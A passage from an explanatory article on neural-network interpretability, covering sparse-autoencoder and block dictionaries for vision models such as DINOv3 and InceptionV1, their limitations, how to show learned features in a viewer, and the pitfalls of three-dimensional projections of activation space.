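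Fel and colleagues also tested the method on artificial data whose features they knew. Their blocks recovered between 93% and 97% of the variation in each feature, against about 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. But they had given the features several dimensions, which a single direction can't represent. The results on DINOv3, a vision transformer trained without labels, are more informative because nobody designed its features. Blocks there used about three dimensions on average, even when they had room for 16.

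One block in DINOv3 seemed to track lighting. The researchers rendered twelve 3D models while moving an artificial sun, and the block's strength varied with the brightness of the scene. This is better evidence than a label based on a few photographs, because the researchers could control and measure the lighting.

### What can go wrong with a dictionary

A user has to choose the size of the dictionary, and there may be no correct size. Eight curve features would each cover about 45 degrees, and 36 would each cover about 10. Both dictionaries could describe the same network well. Blocks reduce this problem, but the user must also choose how many dimensions each block has.

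Features can also change from one training run to the next, because an autoencoder starts from random weights and the reconstruction error may not determine where one feature ends and the next begins. For example, eight curve features centred at 45-degree intervals from 0 degrees do about as well as eight centred halfway between them. Colin and colleagues preferred matrix factorisation partly because it avoids sparse autoencoders' sensitivity to their training settings. Someone using an autoencoder could train it several times and place more trust in features whose directions recur.

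No dictionary reproduces the activations exactly, and what it leaves out may matter. Fel and colleagues made DINOv3's activations less precise and measured how well simple programs could still use them. Performance at classifying images and outlining objects hardly fell when 80% of the variation remained, but estimating depth needed about 90%. These figures may not apply to a dictionary, because rounding errors affect all features a little, whereas a dictionary may miss one feature completely. A feature that occurs in one image out of 10,000 adds almost nothing to the total variation, yet it may determine how the network classifies that image.

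### Putting learned features in a viewer

A viewer can draw learned features in much the same way as channels. The autoencoder calculates each feature's strength at every position, which gives an activation map that fits on a tile. With eight features per channel, though, ResNet-50 would have 212,480 maps instead of 26,560. Most features are inactive at any given position, so the viewer could leave out every map that is black for the current image.

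In the last layer, the viewer can still calculate exact contributions to a class score, as long as it includes the remainder. Suppose two units have mean activations of 3 and 1, and their weights to a class are 2 and −1. The units contribute 6 and −1, so the score is 5. An autoencoder might describe the same activations as

(3, 1) = 1 × (1, 1) + 1.5 × (1, 0) + (0.5, 0),

with two features and a remainder. The first feature contributes 1 × (2 − 1) = 1, the second contributes 1.5 × 2 = 3, and the remainder contributes 0.5 × 2 = 1. A viewer that listed only the two features would leave a fifth of the score unexplained.

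The viewer calculates a feature's connections to the next layer in a similar way. To get the grid of weights from the feature to a channel, it multiplies each unit's grid for that channel by the unit's value in the feature's direction, then adds up the results. Connections from one learned feature to another are harder to draw, for the same reason as with the factors in *Visualizing Weights*.

A feature's number is also specific to its dictionary, because another training run would put a different feature at that number. A link to feature 447 therefore needs to specify the exact dictionary as well as the version of the network.

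A block needs two displays, one for its strength and one for the position within it. Fel and colleagues show strength as a heatmap in one colour, and use different colours for position in a second picture. They also generated images along a path through a DINOv3 block that covers cabbage and cauliflower, and the images changed gradually from leaves to florets.

Some viewers for learned directions already exist. Dey and colleagues made an interactive page for their InceptionV1 components, and the 2025 study of AlexNet's principal components has an online demo. InceptionV1's units have had a public catalogue since 2020, but *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) still listed dashboards showing all its learned features at once as future work.

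### Projecting a layer into three dimensions

A viewer can also show the activation space itself instead of a list of features. Each image or patch becomes a point, and points with similar activations should be close together. For a layer of 512 units, however, the program has to reduce 512 dimensions to three, and the result can be misleading.

Principal component analysis keeps the three directions with the most variation, which may not be the ones that separate the groups. Suppose differences in lighting make activations vary with a standard deviation of 10 in each of three directions. In a fourth direction, the half of the images that show cats are at −5 and the half that show dogs are at 5. The variance is 100 in each of the first three directions but only 25 in the fourth, so the analysis discards it. The cats and dogs then overlap completely in the three remaining dimensions, although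 there is a clear gap between them in the full space.

The curve block in InceptionV1 shows how this could happen with real features. Its three main patterns each need two dimensions, so a three-dimensional view can't show them all. A view of only the second pattern would put curves that face opposite ways at the same point.

A projection can also suggest groups that don't exist. In 512 dimensions, up to 513 points can all be equally far from one another, but in three dimensions only four can. If a layer represents 100 unrelated objects at equal distances, any three-dimensional picture has to put some of them closer together than others. A viewer might then conclude that the network represents teapots and dogs similarly.

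Methods such as t-SNE and UMAP are designed to keep each point's nearest neighbours close to it instead of preserving all distances. They often separate real groups better than principal components do, but they can also split a continuous feature into pieces or show gaps in evenly spread data. The distance between two clumps may mean very little.

Letting the user rotate the data through all 512 dimensions avoids fixing three of them in advance, but makes chance patterns easier to find. With 500 images, there is almost always a direction that separates any 250 of them from the other 250, even if the user picked the two groups at random. A user who finds a convincing separation should therefore check whether it holds for new images.

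A three-dimensional view suits a single block better than a whole layer, since the average block in DINOv3 uses about three dimensions. For a whole layer, the program can still help users spot false groups by highlighting a selected point's nearest neighbours in the full space. If those neighbours are scattered across the scene, the projection created the cluster around that point.
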